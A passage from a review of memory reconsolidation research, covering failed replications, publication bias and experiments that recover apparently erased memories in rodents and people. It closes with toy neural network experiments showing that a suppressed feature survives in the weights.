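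They searched for experiments in which rats or mice received a drug just before or after a brief return to the chamber. They kept those that used the four most common drugs: anisomycin, midazolam, propranolol and MK-801, which blocks NMDA receptors. Two researchers who did not know the results then picked out the experiments in which the theory predicts amnesia, such as those with recent memories and short reminders. This left 95 comparisons from 52 articles, with 1,896 animals. About 80 percent of the comparisons were significant, and only one article reported an overall failure.

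A funnel plot shows each comparison as a point, with the size of the effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error, a measure of imprecision, on the vertical axis. Precise experiments sit near the top and should cluster together, while imprecise ones sit lower and should scatter widely to both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small experiments with weak results go unpublished, there will be a gap at the lower left.

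Egger's test puts a number on this asymmetry by fitting a line:

g = a + b × SE

Here g is the effect in a comparison and SE is its standard error. Without bias, b should be close to 0. A positive b means that less precise experiments tend to report larger effects. In these data b was clearly positive (t = 5.04, p < 0.001), even after allowing for differences between drugs and between research groups.

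Publication bias isn't the only possible cause. Researchers who keep finding large effects may reasonably decide to use fewer animals. There is also a mathematical complication, because the standard error of g depends partly on g itself:

SE ≈ √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

With eight animals in each group, the standard error of the effect size g is 0.50 if g is 0 but about 0.73 if g is 3. An experiment with a very large effect therefore appears lower on the funnel plot than an experiment of the same size with no effect, which can make the plot asymmetric even if no results are withheld. Effects of 3 are common in this literature, so Egger's test alone probably overstates the evidence for publication bias.

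Other evidence points to bias. When Schroyens and colleagues marked the border of statistical significance on the plot, the non-significant area was conspicuously empty and the points were densest at the border. They also asked researchers for unpublished results and obtained 12 comparisons that met their criteria. About 20 percent of these were significant, compared with about 80 percent of the published ones. The unpublished sample is small and may not be representative. It is also incomplete, because three research groups said they had unpublished experiments that qualified but declined to share them.

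The evidence of bias is strongest for midazolam, a sedative, rather than for the protein-synthesis blockers on which the theory was built. For anisomycin and propranolol taken separately, the asymmetry was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between research groups. For MK-801, there was no asymmetry even before that adjustment.

Carneiro, Amorim and Amaral (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of protein synthesis inhibitors*, pooled rodent fear experiments that used these inhibitors. They found robust effects when researchers gave the drugs around training or reactivation, but not around extinction, possibly because there were fewer extinction studies. The timing of the drug and the length of the reminder mattered, as reconsolidation theory predicts. The memory's age and the strength of training were not associated with the size of the effect, although researchers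 often cite both to explain failures.

The meta-analysis by Carneiro and colleagues is the best quantitative support for the rodent findings, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A meta-analysis can't include unreported experiments, so its average can look robust even when many failures are missing. Comparing studies is also a crude way to test for boundary conditions. If experimenters use longer reminders for older memories because they expect to need them, a memory's age could affect the outcome without showing up in the pooled data. Carneiro and colleagues recommend using large, rigorous experiments to confirm associations found by comparing studies.

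### Fear experiments in people

Kindt's laboratory, which ran the first successful human experiments with propranolol, has also published several failures. Bos, Beckers and Kindt reported in 2014 that the drug did not reduce conditioned fear. Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, taught 40 volunteers to expect a shock with certain pictures and gave them propranolol after a reminder the next day. Half of the volunteers saw the reminder against a new background, which the team thought would keep the memory from destabilising. The team expected the drug to work only in the other half, but it worked in neither group.

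In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues then tried to repeat one of the laboratory's most important results. In the original experiment, a shock followed every second appearance of a picture. The next day, one appearance without a shock should have produced no prediction error, two should have produced one, and four should have produced several. Propranolol reduced fear only in the group with a single prediction error. This strongly supported the idea that destabilisation requires some prediction error, but not too much.

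The replication involved 91 people in three groups, all of whom took propranolol after the reminder. Stemerding and colleagues changed the pictures, because a pilot with the original ones had not produced good learning, and they explained the every-second-time rule more clearly. They found no evidence of a reconsolidation effect in the single-surprise group. But the other two groups, whose fear should have survived, did not show the expected difference in startle between the shock picture and the safe one. Without surviving fear for comparison, the experiment couldn't properly test whether a single surprise had made the drug effective. It does show that the original result is difficult to reproduce, even in the laboratory that first reported it.

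Chalkia and colleagues tested the claim that extinction soon after a reminder prevents fear from returning in people. They reanalysed the data from Schiller's 2010 experiment and repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance. The new volunteers showed no persistent reduction in fear. In an earlier experiment, Chalkia's team had found that propranolol reduced the expression of fear while the drug was active, but not permanently.

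### Memories without fear

In 2003, Walker and colleagues published a finger-tapping experiment that became a standard example of reconsolidation in people. Participants learned to tap a sequence such as 4-1-3-4-2. The next day, some of them practised it briefly and then immediately learned a new sequence. By the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had dropped by about 57 percent. People who learned the new sequence without first practising the old one that day showed no loss.

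Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, ran four direct replications with 64 participants. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent on average. The combined Bayes factor in favour of no impairment was 5.7 for accuracy and 36 for speed. Including the original result lowered the accuracy figure to 2.1. The original loss was almost entirely in accuracy, so the overall evidence against it is weaker than the replications alone suggest.

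In three further experiments, 48 people memorised strings of numbers or letters resembling phone numbers or passwords. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect recall, those who recalled the old string before learning a new one scored 0.64 on the final test, and those who did not scored 0.49. The difference was not significant, but reconsolidation theory predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

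Walker and Stickgold replied with several possible reasons for the failures. Hardwicke and Shanks answered in *Reply to Walker and Stickgold* that these were guesses made after the results were known, and that they did not fit the results well. For example, Walker and Stickgold objected to a change in the instructions, but this affected only the third and fourth experiments. They also objected to unusually small overnight gains in speed, but these occurred only in the first. Neither objection applies to the second experiment, which used the original researchers' software and also found no effect.

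van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, obtained a more ambiguous result with 96 students and a set of pictures. A week after seeing the pictures, some students recalled them, some learned new ones, some did both and some did neither. Recognition accuracy the next day was 64 percent after both, 66 percent after new learning alone, 73 percent after recall alone and 76 percent after neither. New learning seems to have made the old pictures harder to recognise, but recalling them first made little difference. The Bayes factor for that critical comparison was 2 in favour of an effect, which is too weak to support either side.

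Other results with motor skills also conflict. De Beukelaar, Woolley and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsolidation of Motor Memories Is a Time-Dependent Process*, tested 48 people and reported that tapping a learned sequence just ten times made it vulnerable again. *Re-stepping into the same river* (2017) attributes impairment of an established motor skill to competition between memories, not to a failure of reconsolidation. If so, the old memory could have survived intact.

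### Clinical trials and recent experiments

*Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review, reports that propranolol gave encouraging results in healthy volunteers but inconsistent ones across randomised trials in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of the encouraging early evidence in patients came from three open-label trials that Brunet and colleagues reported in 2011. Patients and researchers in an open-label trial know who is receiving the treatment, so patients' expectations can affect how they feel afterwards.

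Clinical trials are also a poor test of the mechanism. A patient who repeatedly describes a traumatic event during treatment may improve through ordinary extinction, with or without the drug. Conversely, a treatment might fail because the patient's memory is years old, even if the same treatment works on a fear that a volunteer learned the day before.

*Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (2025) reports that a lasting reduction in fear among people with spider phobia also depended on meeting a spider again within days of the treatment. This might explain some of the inconsistency between trials. But people may also learn from the second encounter that spiders are harmless, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit to a change in the original memory.

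Researchers continue to publish positive results in animals, including the PKMζ experiments of 2025. In *Propofol Modulates Fear Memory Reconsolidation by Inhibiting D2 Receptor‐Expressing Neurons* (2026), mice given the anaesthetic propofol after a reminder showed less return of fear following later extinction. *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity* (2026) reports reduced freezing in animals given ayahuasca, a psychoactive plant brew, 20 minutes before a reminder or three hours after it. These experiments extend the idea to new drugs, so they don't measure how often other laboratories would reproduce the older results.

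### Did the reminder destabilise the memory?

Defenders of the theory reply that a reminder may bring back a memory without destabilising it. In that case the drug had no reconsolidation to block, so the failed replication did not test the theory.

There is evidence for this. In one laboratory's midazolam experiments, the effect was 0.04 after a one-minute reminder, 3.53 after four minutes and 2.96 after five. In another laboratory, a one-minute reminder produced no amnesia but a two-minute reminder did. Unpublished studies can't easily explain such differences between rats given the same drug. The experiments that blocked CaMKII or GluN2B-containing receptors support the same interpretation.

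Failed destabilisation is less convincing as an explanation of every failed replication. Luyten and colleagues point out that their rats clearly remembered the tone, that hearing it without a shock should have surprised them, and that their procedures closely matched ones that had worked elsewhere. They could not rule out a failure of destabilisation, but nothing in their design made it likely. Their rats came from a different supplier, so small genetic differences or early experiences might have mattered. But if the theory depends on such subtle differences, its predictions may not hold from one rat colony to another, let alone in patients.

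The proposed boundary conditions can also conflict. If surprise triggers destabilisation, omitting the shock should work best when every earlier cue came with one, but *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012) notes that the successful human studies had tended to use less consistent pairings. Timing is just as uncertain. Schroyens and colleagues excluded experiments with injections more than an hour after the reminder because they did not expect injections that late to cause amnesia, yet in the ayahuasca experiment an effect at three hours was taken as evidence of disrupted reconsolidation.

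Conditions this uncertain make the theory hard to refute as long as researchers infer destabilisation only from later amnesia. An independent marker, such as a measurable change in the brain soon after the reminder, would give the theory something to lose:

| Marker after the reminder | Drug reduces later fear | Drug does not reduce later fear |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The theory predicts this | Evidence against the theory, if the drug reached its target |
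| Absent | Evidence against the theory or the marker | The theory predicts this |

Several candidate markers exist. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* (2020) describes a temporary drop in AMPA receptors that contain the GluA2 subunit. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* (2011) reports increased breakdown of Shank, a synaptic protein, in the amygdala after rats retrieved a fear memory.

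Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*, used GluA2 to investigate their own failures to produce amnesia. In 11 experiments, they gave mice propranolol after returning them to a chamber where they had been shocked, and in three of these they also tested anisomycin. They varied the number and strength of the shocks, the volume of the propranolol injection and the time of day, but found no reliable amnesia. The closest result was a borderline effect when they pooled two experiments (p = 0.059), and it did not recur when they repeated the procedure.

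In a twelfth experiment, Cox and colleagues killed the mice an hour after the reminder and measured GluA2 at synapses in the hippocampus. Mice that had learned to fear the chamber had about as much GluA2 as mice that had never received a shock. They conclude that the reminder probably did not destabilise the memory. They also mention a study in rats that found no change in Shank.

This is better evidence than the missing amnesia alone, but it falls in the bottom right of the table, where the theory and its rivals predict the same result. If reminders never destabilised memories, the mice would also have shown no change in GluA2 and no amnesia. The experiment also didn't include mice whose memories were known to have destabilised, so the measurement might have missed a real change. A better experiment would use two reminders, one that reliably lowers GluA2 and one that doesn't. The theory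 would predict amnesia only after the first. Because measuring GluA2 means killing the animal, researchers would have to compare separate groups that had received identical training and reminders.

Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet observe reconsolidation directly in people. Expectancy ratings measure only surprise, and the group's experiment shows that much can still go wrong even when experimenters control surprise carefully.

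### What survives the dispute

Reminder-dependent amnesia could still be real despite these failures. The Leuven group produced it twice in the original laboratory, and neither they nor Cox and colleagues claim that earlier successes were false. Sceptics were not the only people to report failures. Kindt, who co-authored the mouse study and several of the human studies, co-founded a clinic that offers reconsolidation-based treatments.

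The failed replications undermine the impression that the effect is large and easy to obtain. Researchers planning an experiment should expect a smaller average effect than the published one, and should first check that their chosen animals, reminder and drug produce amnesia. The evidence is weakest for using new learning after a reminder to disrupt memories in people, where direct replications have failed for both fear and motor memories. It is stronger for protein-synthesis blockers in rodents, particularly when researchers infuse them into the brain. None of the failed animal replications described here used that method, so none was a direct attempt to replicate the central experiment of 2000.

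## Tests of whether the lost memory is still stored

Some laboratories produce amnesia by giving a drug after a reminder, although Luyten and colleagues could not do so for rats' fear of a tone. In some experiments, researchers have brought the lost memory back by waiting, giving a weak shock, giving the drug again, or stimulating the neurons that were active during learning. Several losses that looked like erasure have therefore turned out to be suppression.

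### Waiting and weak shocks

The simplest recovery test is to wait. In *Behavioral impairments caused by injections of the protein synthesis inhibitor anisomycin*, Lattal and Abel (2004) trained mice to fear a chamber and injected them with anisomycin either after the training or after a later reminder, when the mice were returned to the chamber. Both groups froze less than control mice the next day. After 21 days, the mice injected after training still froze less, but those injected after the reminder froze as much as the controls. The length of the reminder made no difference, and the recovery was specific to the original chamber.

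Lattal and Abel conclude that a temporary memory loss is unlikely to reflect a failure to store the memory again. Their result also suggests that a test of whether a memory loss is permanent should last for weeks.

In *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, Trent, Barnes and colleagues (2015) studied a kind of amnesia that had seemed permanent in their laboratory's earlier work, because neither time nor recreating the drug state had reversed it. They gave rats one 0.5-milliamp shock in a chamber and, two days later, returned them to it for two minutes as a reminder. In separate experiments, they tried three ways of blocking reconsolidation in the hippocampus. Two used short genetic strands, infused 90 minutes before the reminder, to reduce production of Zif268 or Arc, proteins that neurons make soon after recall. The third used anisomycin, given immediately after the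 reminder.

All three treatments reduced freezing when the rats returned to the chamber two days later. At the end of that test, the experimenters gave a shock of 0.25 milliamps, which is too weak to make an untrained rat fear a chamber. Two days later, the rats froze as much as they had before the treatment, and they still did more than a month after the weak shock. Each group had only five or six rats.

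A shock too weak to create a new fear might still strengthen what remained of the old one. To test this, Trent and colleagues gave some of the rats a second infusion of the strands against Zif268 before the weak shock, because strengthening a memory requires Zif268. The fear still came back. It also came back when they added strands against BDNF, a protein needed for new learning, and when they infused anisomycin right after the weak shock.

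Rats that received the Zif268 or Arc strands a second time froze as little at the start of the test, before the weak shock, as rats that received an inactive infusion the second time. They should have frozen more if they could recall the memory only in the state that the first infusion had produced. Both groups recovered after the shock. The anisomycin experiment tested this explanation less directly, because the second infusion came after the test and every rat that had received anisomycin once received it twice. But those rats froze in the chamber more than a month after their last dose.

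Trent and colleagues propose that Zif268 and Arc normally inhibit extinction, so that blocking them lets even a two-minute reminder extinguish the fear. Their evidence is that Arc rose more after a two-minute reminder than after a ten-minute one, and that blocking Arc had no clear effect on the extinction produced by ten minutes in the chamber. But they overstate their case when they argue that a single rescue favours extinction, because a weak shock might revive a memory that was inaccessible for some other reason. The treatments reached only the hippocampus, and Trent and colleagues accept that reconsolidation may exist for emotional memories stored in the amygdala.

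### Amnesia as a change of internal state

Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2019), in *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*, propose instead that a memory in active use takes in information about the animal's internal state, including the effects of any drug. When the animal is later tested without the drug, some of the cues that would normally bring the memory back are missing.

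These tests go back to early work on amnesia. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* reports that one group used a reminder shock to restore a memory lost after an electroconvulsive shock, and that another caused amnesia by chilling animals and reversed it by chilling them again before the test. *Rehebbilitating Memory*, a 2016 commentary by Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio, describes similar results with drugs that block protein synthesis. A second dose before the test could reverse the amnesia whether the first dose was given after training or after a reminder, and whether it went into the body or directly into the brain.

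Reconsolidation blockade does not easily explain these results. If the drug had stopped the brain from storing the memory again, another dose should not bring the memory back. The internal-state account may also explain why treated rats still show fear a few hours after the reminder. The drug might still be acting then, so the rat's state would still match the one stored with the memory.

*The effect of ketamine on the consolidation and extinction of contextual fear* reports a similar result for initial learning. Rats that received ketamine before training froze much less than controls 48 hours later, which looked like a failure of consolidation. When they received ketamine again before another test, they froze about as much as the controls. The analysis included only 12 rats. Experiments of this kind also need animals that never learned the fear but receive the drug before the test, in case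 the drug itself causes freezing.

Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, tested the account in people, using mood as the internal state. New information altered an older memory only when participants were in the same mood during learning, reminder and test. This supports the account for changes to memories of events, but the experiments did not try to produce amnesia and then reverse it.

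Trent and colleagues repeated the infusion, and the second infusion alone did not restore the memory, which counts against the account. The account gives most weight to salient changes, so its supporters could reply that the genetic strands produced no state that a rat would notice. Unless they specify in advance which treatments are salient enough, the account will be as hard to refute as reconsolidation theory with its boundary conditions.

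### Stimulating the neurons that were active during learning

A weak shock or a second dose of a drug affects far more of the brain than the memory being tested. *United states of amnesia* (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018) describes a more precise method. Experimenters genetically alter mice so that neurons active during a chosen period are labelled with channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a cell fire when blue light reaches it. The antibiotic doxycycline in the mice's food prevents labelling, so the experimenters withdraw it shortly before training. They can later reactivate the labelled cells with light from an optical fibre.

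In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory used this method to study amnesia. The researchers labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice learned to fear a chamber. Immediately after training, they injected either anisomycin or saline. The next day, the mice given anisomycin froze much less in the chamber than those given saline.

A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber for 12 minutes and switched the light off and on in three-minute periods. Both groups froze only while the light was on, and the amount of freezing did not differ between them. The next day, in the original chamber without the light, the anisomycin group still had amnesia.

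The light itself did not seem to frighten the mice, because it caused no freezing in mice that had labelled cells but had explored the chamber without receiving a shock. It also caused no freezing when the researchers had silenced CA1, a later stage of the hippocampal circuit, during training. Light could therefore revive a memory that the drug had made inaccessible, but not one that had never formed.

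The researchers also looked for the physical changes that neuroscientists expect after consolidation. In the saline group, labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than their unlabelled neighbours. The anisomycin group did not show these differences. But labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to labelled cells in CA3, the next region, than to unlabelled ones there. In the forum by Poo and colleagues, members of the laboratory suggest that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strength of the synapses determines how easily an ordinary cue can retrieve it. The laboratory later called such traces "silent" engrams in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018).

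The laboratory also gave anisomycin after a reminder, to block reconsolidation rather than consolidation. The next day, the 11 mice given anisomycin froze less than the 11 given saline. A day after that, light on the labelled cells made both groups freeze. This is the laboratory's most important experiment for the question of erasure, because the drug had caused the kind of amnesia that researchers attribute to blocked reconsolidation.

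Freezing alone doesn't show that a mouse remembers a particular place, because the light might have activated a surviving connection to fear circuits without making the mouse recall the chamber. Another of the laboratory's experiments makes this less likely. Mice explored a chamber without a shock and then received anisomycin or saline. Later, the researchers activated the labelled cells with light while shocking the mice elsewhere. Mice in both groups then froze in the original chamber but not in a different one, and the two groups froze about equally. The cells must still have carried some information about the original chamber.

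Light stimulation also changes the excitability of unlabelled neurons nearby, according to the 2026 review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, so the labelled cells may not account for all of the improvement. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan recommend giving any treatment for amnesia to normal animals as well, to detect general effects on arousal or attention. The saline and no-shock groups in the 2015 experiment address much of this concern, but researchers can't use them to identify every neuron that contributed to the recovered behaviour.

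Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, agrees that the memory survived but doubts that the labelled cells store it. Exercise enlarges a muscle, and stimulating the muscle might reproduce the movement, but the muscle does not contain a record of the movement. Synapses also strengthen after epileptic seizures and electrical stimulation, so their strengthening is not specific to memory. Gisquet-Verrier also argues that if a second dose of the drug can restore recall without light, strong synapses can't be necessary for retrieval. These objections concern where the brain stores the memory and how it retrieves it, and they don't support the idea that anisomycin erased it.

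### Recovering memories from infancy

Some memories that animals forget naturally can be recovered in the same way. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, Guskjolen and colleagues used light to bring back forgotten infant memories in adult mice. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) trained 17-day-old mice to fear a chamber. The mice still showed the fear a day later, but after eight days they froze no more than mice that had never been shocked. Adult mice still remembered after eight days.

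When the mice were 63 days old, Power and colleagues put them in another chamber and used light to stimulate the dentate gyrus cells they had labelled when the mice were infants. The mice froze while the light was on, but mice that had received no shock in infancy did not. Stimulating labelled cells in CA1 also made the mice freeze at 4 pulses per second, but not at 20.

To make the recovery last, the researchers labelled cells while infant mice explored a chamber, and later activated those cells with light while giving the adults shocks somewhere else. Afterwards, these mice froze more in the infancy chamber than mice that had received the shocks without the light. Power and colleagues call this a permanent reinstatement of the infant memory. The mice did regain access to their memory of the chamber, but their fear of it came from the new shocks.

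### Weakening synapses directly

Experimenters can also try to remove a memory by changing the synapses that supposedly store it. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman reason that if changes in synaptic strength store memories, reversing those changes should erase a memory, and producing the same changes in an untrained animal should create it. They find very little evidence that anyone has created a memory this way.

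In a 2014 experiment that Poo and colleagues describe, Nabavi and colleagues used light both as the cue for a learned fear and to change the strength of synapses in the amygdala. Weakening the synapses impaired the animals' fear response to the cue, and strengthening them again restored it. Guskjolen and Cembrowski cite several studies in which weakening a memory's synapses caused forgetting and strengthening them brought the memory back.

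The fear may have returned because the trace had survived in a weak form, or because the experimenters, by choosing which cells to stimulate, supplied some of the information that the animal had lost. If the weakening had returned every synapse to its strength before training, strengthening the same synapses would rebuild the memory. The best control is an animal that never learned the fear but receives the same strengthening. If it shows no fear, something from the original training must have survived in the trained animals.

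In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi's team chose a more selective target, dendritic spines that had recently enlarged during learning. Spines enlarge as their synapses strengthen, as Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017) explain in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. Shrinking these recently enlarged spines with light impaired the learned skill. Hoshiba and colleagues take the result as direct evidence that recall requires these structural changes.

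This is more consistent with the 2015 amnesia experiment than it first appears. Hoshiba and colleagues suggest that ordinary cues need strengthened synapses to activate the right group of neurons, whereas light can activate them directly. If so, shrinking the spines might block access to a skill while leaving its pattern of connections in place.

Measuring savings, or how much faster a skill is relearned than it was first learned, could show how much of the skill had survived the shrinking. Poo and colleagues describe a study in which animals relearned a motor task faster and without growing new spines. The visual cortex of mice adapted to a second eye closure in much the same way.

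### A temporary loss of fear in people

Fear can also disappear temporarily without drugs or direct changes to synapses. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure that Schiller's group had introduced, in which people receive a reminder shortly before extinction. They measured fear by changes in skin conductance. In their first experiment, with 57 adults, fear returned 30 minutes after extinction in the group without the reminder but not in the group with it.

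Another 79 adults learned to fear two cues and received a reminder of only one. Ni and colleagues tested separate groups at three delays:

| Delay after extinction | Cue with a reminder | Cue without a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Fear did not return | Fear did not return |
| 6 hours | Fear returned | Fear returned |
| 24 hours | Fear did not return | Fear returned |

In a third experiment, with 75 adults, Ni and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling thoughts and actions. Other participants received the pulses at the top of the head as a comparison. When tested soon after extinction, only people who had received both a reminder and the comparison stimulation showed no return of fear. In this group, and in the 30-minute group of the previous experiment, people who said they were better at controlling unwanted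 thoughts showed less return of fear.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex briefly suppresses the memory and that a change during reconsolidation causes the later loss. The return of fear at six hours counts against erasure as the cause of the loss at 30 minutes, assuming the groups tested at those times were otherwise alike. The result at 24 hours is harder to interpret, because fear could be absent then for the same reason as at 30 minutes.

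One reviewer of Ni and colleagues' paper argued that short-term suppression might be the basis of the longer-lasting loss. Another raised a question about the second cue, which had never received a reminder, yet fear of it was missing at 30 minutes. The reviewer questioned whether this showed a general effect, as Ni and colleagues believe, or a failure to reproduce the difference found in the first experiment.

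The reviewers also had doubts about the measurements. Ni and colleagues calculated the return of fear by subtracting the response to a safe cue from the response to a shock cue, so a strong response to the safe cue could make fear seem absent. When they checked, the change in response to the safe cue differed between the three delays (p = 0.0067). They replied that the comparison is needed because responses to the safe cue tend to fall with time. This reply doesn't establish how much of the pattern was caused by the safe cue.

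Exclusions added to the uncertainty. In the first experiment, the researchers sent eight people home after the first day because their skin barely responded to the shock, and all eight were in the group without a reminder. The team had tested different groups on different days and suspected that unheated rooms were responsible. The prefrontal result is still interesting, but it needs a replication that randomly assigns people to groups within each day.

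### Why one recovery outweighs many failures

A single clean recovery can refute the claim that an intervention completely erased a memory. No number of failed recoveries can prove the claim, because a different test might have succeeded. In three of the cases above, one test found nothing and another brought the behaviour back:

| Lost memory | Test that failed | Test that worked |
|---|---|---|
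| Rats' fear after a reminder and Zif268 strands | Waiting, or recreating the drug state | A weak shock |
| Mice's fear after training and anisomycin | Waiting 21 days | Light on labelled cells |
| Mice's fear from infancy | Light on CA1 cells at 20 pulses per second | Light on the same region at 4 pulses per second |

The anisomycin results come from different laboratories, so the amnesia may not have been the same in each. Still, a researcher who saw only the middle column could easily have concluded that all three memories were gone.

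Bayes' rule shows how much a failed test should count:

odds of erasure after the test = odds before the test × P(no recovery | erased) / P(no recovery | still stored)

Suppose a test never produces a false recovery and would revive a surviving memory half the time. Each failure to recover the memory then doubles the odds that it was erased, and three independent failures raise even odds to eight to one, or about 89 percent. But if the test can't reach that kind of trace at all, it will fail whether or not the memory was erased, so its failure isn't evidence either way. Real tests are also rarely independent, because whatever blocks a memory from one cue may block it from the next.

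A successful recovery is decisive only if the test could not have produced the behaviour by itself. The most useful comparison is with an animal that never formed the memory but is given the same test. The Tonegawa laboratory made this comparison using mice that had never received a shock, and Trent and colleagues checked that their weak shock did not frighten untrained rats.

Defenders of reconsolidation blockade can still reply that the drug destroyed part of the trace, and that recovery shows only that some of it was left. Even if the treated animals freeze as much as controls, this doesn't settle the question, because freezing is a crude measure of fear and a damaged memory might be enough to produce a normal response when the stimulation is strong. Experimenters could look for hidden damage with finer measures, such as how well an animal distinguishes the original chamber from similar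 ones, or how weak a reminder can still revive the fear.

They can also reply that the test itself rebuilt the memory. A shock too weak for an untrained rat to learn from might still restore a memory from its remaining fragments. Trent and colleagues reduced this risk by blocking new learning during the weak shock, but they could not be sure the block was complete. Activating labelled cells with light is less likely to rebuild a memory within minutes, particularly as the mice in the 2015 experiment still had amnesia the next day when the light was off.

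Both replies imply that erasure was incomplete, because the intervention left either a partly damaged trace or fragments of an old one. Experimenters would have to measure savings against untrained animals to find out how much was left.

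## Small networks in which the stored feature can be traced

Much of the dispute about amnesia continues because nobody can identify the exact physical change that stores a rat's memory and check whether it has gone. Experimenters can make the equivalent check for a feature stored in a small artificial network. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog. Experimenters who generate the inputs themselves know every feature in advance and can follow each one through the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that this is impossible in real models, where nobody knows the true list of features.

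### Two features on one axis

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call superposition. Their simplest example stores two features, A and B, in a single number h:

h = x_A − x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the strengths of the two features in the input. The network reads A back as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. If the input contains only A, at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 for A and 0 for B. If it contains only B, at strength 0.5, then h = −0.5 and the outputs are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The network recovers each feature exactly when it appears alone, although both share one axis.

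This method fails when both features are present. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, h is 0.3, so the network outputs 0.3 for A and 0 for B. But if each feature independently appears in one input out of ten, they appear together in only one out of a hundred, and the saved space may be worth the occasional error. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with a ReLU start to use superposition as features become rarer. Linear networks never do, because without the ReLU an input containing only A at 0.8 would produce −0.8 for B.

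Two features, A and B, form an antipodal pair if they point in exactly opposite directions. Deleting their shared axis would remove both. A network that has to keep outputting A can instead suppress B at the output.

### Restoring a single bias

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this kind of silencing in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. An encoder E compresses the list into four hidden numbers, h = Ex, and a decoder reconstructs it:

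x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

U is a table of weights, and b contains one bias per output, a constant that the network adds before applying the ReLU. Each column of E determines how one feature contributes to the hidden numbers. In the main experiments, the team set the columns for A and B by hand, with opposite directions and a length of 0.2 each, and kept the encoder fixed while training the decoder.

They then trained the decoder to suppress B by minimising the average of

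(1/16) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²

The sum rewards accurate reconstruction of all 16 features, including B, while the last term penalises any output for B 16 times as heavily. The best compromise would be to report B at 1/17 of its true strength, which would leave it just as detectable as before. In practice, many of the networks almost always reported 0 for B.

Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for one that doesn't, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. In 100 networks with an antipodal pair, AUROC after suppression was 0.505. Restoring a single number, B's old bias, raised it to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored. Recovery was incomplete, and with the threshold set for about 1 percent false alarms, the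 100 networks detected only 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B.

The reason lies in the score that the network computes before the ReLU. For an input containing only B, at strength m, this score is

z = qm + b_B

where q measures how strongly B raises its own score and b_B is B's bias. In all 100 networks q was still positive. Take an invented case with q = 0.5 and a suppressed bias of −0.6. Even at full strength, B scores only −0.1, and the ReLU turns this into 0. If the bias goes back to −0.05, B scores 0.45 and becomes visible, while A on its own scores −0.55 and stays at 0.

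### Why a larger output can be a false recovery

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes every negative score positive. In the invented case, the network's output for B is now 0.1 when the input is B alone, but 1.1 when the input is A alone.

The same thing happened in the experiment. AUROC for telling B alone from A alone was 0 in all 100 networks, and on mixed inputs it was 0.159. Even an empty input produced an average output of 0.766 for B. Yet on inputs that contained B, the average squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, almost the same as the 0.223 achieved by restoring the bias. Testing only those inputs would have made the two repairs look equally good. Inputs without B serve as a control here, as mice that never received a shock do in the experiments with light.

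An AUROC of 0.159 is far enough below 0.5 to show that information about B survives, since reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.841. The network still has not regained the ability to recognise B, because it ranks its inputs backwards.

B's survival in these experiments is unsurprising, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge, because a fixed encoder can't lose anything. Whether the one-number repair works also depends on the design. In networks with an extra trainable layer, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. When GELU, a smoother function, replaced the ReLU, suppression cut B's output by a factor of about 19 but barely affected the networks' ability to detect B (AUROC was 0.853 before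 and 0.851 after).

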